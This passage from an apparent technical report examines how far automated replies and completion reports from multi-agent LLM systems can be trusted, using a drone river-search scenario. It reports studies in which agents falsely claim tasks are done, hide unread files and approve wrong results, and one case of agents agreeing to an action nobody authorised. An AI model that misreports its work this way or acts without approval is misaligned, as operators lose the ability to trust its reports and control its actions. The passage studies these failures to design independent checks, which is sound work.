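| 15 milliseconds | 17 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 milliseconds | 8 to 9 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 milliseconds | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 milliseconds | 0 | 7.2 |

The check gave correct answers at every speed, but the code skipped it more often as it became slower, so the agent repeated itself. Raising the time limit to 500 milliseconds at the slowest speed still left 1.6 duplicates.

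The effect depends on the time limit, which the experimenters chose, and Khan developed the fast database used in the test. Their comparison with a simpler method may be more useful. When the code loaded the record once at the start of each turn and made no further checks, the agent repeated only 0.4 to 0.6 investigations. If a force can't check every action, checking once per batch may be much better than checking the first few actions and letting the rest through.

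Some messages between agents can go without much loss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, studied an agent that normally waits for a helper's message before answering a question. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent estimates how confident it is before it sees the message.
2. On a set of trial questions, the researchers count how often the message would have changed its answer at each level of confidence.
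3. They pick a confidence threshold above which, according to a statistical test, at most 5% of answers would change. The chance that this guarantee is wrong is no more than 2%.
4. In use, the agent skips the message when its confidence is above the threshold. If no threshold passes the test, it always waits.

With one pair of models, the agent skipped 68% of the messages, which changed 1.9% of the answers it gave without them. It kept 3.24 of the 3.41 percentage points of accuracy that the messages added and saved about 0.4 seconds per question. In a system of three agents, it skipped the verifying agent on 40% of questions and kept nearly all of that agent's benefit.

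Even within the 5% guarantee, the method could lose almost all of its benefit. If 5% of the answers to 68% of the questions changed for the worse, accuracy would fall by 3.4 points. Passing the test also takes at least 135 trial questions above the threshold, even if no answer changes. Most of the successful tests used multiple-choice questions, and the method failed to certify any threshold for a set of mathematics problems. Orders to attack are rarer and more varied than either kind of question, so a force would struggle to use this method to show that it can safely drop a reply.

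### Orders that fixed code can check

Another way to save time is to shorten the message and let fixed code handle it. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two agents in the video game Minecraft. One agent might know that the team has to deliver a crafting table, while only the other knows which of them must build it.

Each proposal uses a compact notation to list the sender's own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. Fixed code checks that the two halves fit together, for example that one agent hands over the same planks that the other expects. The agents have a commitment only after this check passes. If the request is complete, the receiver can carry it out without calling its model. Afterwards, code inspects the inventories and chests to confirm that the planks changed hands and the table arrived.

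With a small local model, the agents took a median of 2.27 seconds to reach a commitment when they used a short message format with set fields, and 7.13 seconds when they discussed the work in ordinary sentences. They completed all 128 test tasks with either method. Most of the time saved came from brevity, since a wordier format with the same fields took 7.07 seconds. With a larger hosted model, the short format reduced the median only from 5.52 to 4.38 seconds.

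The saving in bandwidth was larger. The average exchange with the local model shrank from 1,061 bytes to 76. Ignoring any extra formatting, the compact version would fit in one Link 16 time slot, while the conversational one would need ten.

Compact, checkable orders can still be wrong. In trials where a model had to work out the assignment from a written description, 2,198 tasks failed after the agents had made a commitment. In 2,181 of them, the agents did exactly what they had agreed to do but the assignment was wrong, so both WILCO and a completion report would have been true.

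A better model could prevent many such errors by taking about a second longer per order. On 640 new descriptions, a local model chose the right assignment 95.94% of the time in about 0.4 seconds, and a hosted one 99.97% of the time in 1.4 seconds. Over 1,000 orders, the hosted model would take 990 seconds longer and prevent about 40 errors, or roughly 25 seconds per error prevented. By the break-even rule, the extra time is worthwhile for almost any order that doesn't have to be carried out before a missile arrives.

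### How often "done" is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) contains the largest comparison of completion reports with the actual state of a system. It covers 9,876 recorded runs in which models from eight families handled simulated customer-service requests. After each run, a program checked whether the database was in the correct state. Advani then searched the closing messages of the failed runs for claims of success, such as an agent saying it had processed a refund. Human readers agreed with this classification in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

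The last column below is a rough estimate, which assumes that every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

| Service | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tests, about one in nine reports of "done" was false. The rate was far lower in the telecom test, where a simulated customer could check the result on a device. Advani thinks independent checking may explain the difference but cautions that one setting with such checking can't prove it.

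Advani also examined an older set of runs in which agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database when they finished. In 75.8% of the failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success". This figure excludes two types of agent that wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

Using a second model to detect false reports of success worked poorly. Advani asked five models to judge whether runs had succeeded, with several sets of instructions. Given one false success and one real one, the best combination of model and instructions rated the false one as more suspicious less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing language seems to have misled the judging models. A simple statistical program based on word patterns scored 83% on tasks it was not trained on, and took about a millisecond instead of a few seconds. It needs labelled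 examples from the same kind of work, which a force may not have for a new type of mission.

Better instructions and clearer error messages also reduce false reports. After a tool failed, the six models tested in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses under basic instructions, 9.3% when told to be open about failures, and 0.8% under structured rules that tied their claims to evidence. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), models mostly report a failure honestly when the tool's output states it, and invent results when they have to infer it. A drone's camera should therefore return "no image" instead of an empty file.

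These rules may not help as much when the agent leaves work undone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files and left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In the river search, a drone might similarly photograph two thirds of the bank and report all of it clear.

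Agents can also fail to report work they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents acting in a simulated environment. One model reached its goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had only four such runs. Whether an agent reports completion is therefore weak evidence of whether it succeeded.

Adding more agents doesn't remove the problem, because they can fail at checking too. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in over 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same scheme and reports that 23.5% of failures were in verification. These are stopping too early (6.2%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) and approving a wrong result (9.1%). With one model, wrong approvals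 occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

### When the checker shares the error

Suppose a language model turns 1,000 orders into tasks and misreads 20 of them. A second model compares each task with its order. If the second model shares 80% of the misreadings, it accepts 16 of the wrong tasks and catches at most 4. An independent check that finds 90% of the errors catches 18.

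If neither check raises false alarms, 16 of the 996 tasks that the second model accepts are wrong, or 1.6%. Without any check, 2% were wrong, so the second model's approval adds very little assurance. Of the 982 tasks that pass the independent check, 2 are wrong, or 0.2%. A third model with the same misreadings would accept the same 16 wrong tasks, but an operator might find three matching approvals more convincing than one.

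The 80% is an assumption, and the true figure for military orders is unknown. It is likely to be high when both models come from the same family, or when the order itself is ambiguous. Three kinds of checker differ in how much error they share with the agent and how long they take:

| Checker | Delay | Independence from the agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language model | About 1 to 6 seconds | Low if it is a similar model reading the same text | Orders that both models misread |
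| Fixed rule | Often under a millisecond | High if it uses data the operator entered separately | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| Sensor reading | Often short, but the action may have to start first | High for what physically happened | A wrong order carried out correctly |

For the river search, the operator could draw the search area on a map as well as describing it in words. A fixed rule would compare the drawn coordinates with those in the autopilot command and stop the drone if the model had confused north and south. The drone's position would also reveal the mistake, but only after the drone had set off. Sensors also make errors, and in the robot test 3 of the hosted models' 61 violations happened because the sensor overstated the distance to a person.

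At 4.4 seconds per order, the second model takes 4,400 seconds to check 1,000 orders and catches 4 errors, which is 1,100 seconds per error caught. A fixed rule that takes a millisecond per order and catches only 10 of the 20 errors takes a tenth of a second per error caught. It makes sense to run the rule on every order and use the second model only for questions that no rule covers, such as whether "the usual area" means the north bank.

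### What automated replies are good for

Even unreliable replies can be worth recording. If an agent reports at 14:05 that it has started but the drone's position never changes, an investigator can start from that mismatch. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that progress reports written by a model are useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when trusted software can determine the same state.

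Machine receipts still reveal lost messages, and fixed code can watch for them without asking the model anything.

An expected reply also gives the system a point at which to stop. Fixed code can block a task until the readback matches the order, which satisfies the three conditions for a useful automated reply. This check works badly if it relies on the model to write something each time. In one test in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, software ended any run when the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers stopped 22.7% of the runs before the work was finished, while premature claims of completion stopped only 1.6%. Software that tracked progress by itself would have avoided most of these stops.

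The main argument against automated replies is that they give false assurance. An operator who sees "received, understood, complete" from every drone may stop checking the drones' images. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy. It also finds that groups of agents agree too early and ignore corrections. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how common this is.

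Agents can also agree on something that nobody authorised. Suppose the planning agent proposes extending the river search across a border, the drone's agent accepts, and a monitoring agent reports that the two plans match. Every reply is accurate, but no person has approved the flight. Zhu and colleagues produced a harmless version of this when they replaced one agent's response with an incorrect one. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but they never completed the task as originally assigned.

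More replies between the agents would not have helped, because the agents already agreed. A fixed rule could block the flight unless a person has issued an approval code for it. The rule works only if no agent can issue the code.
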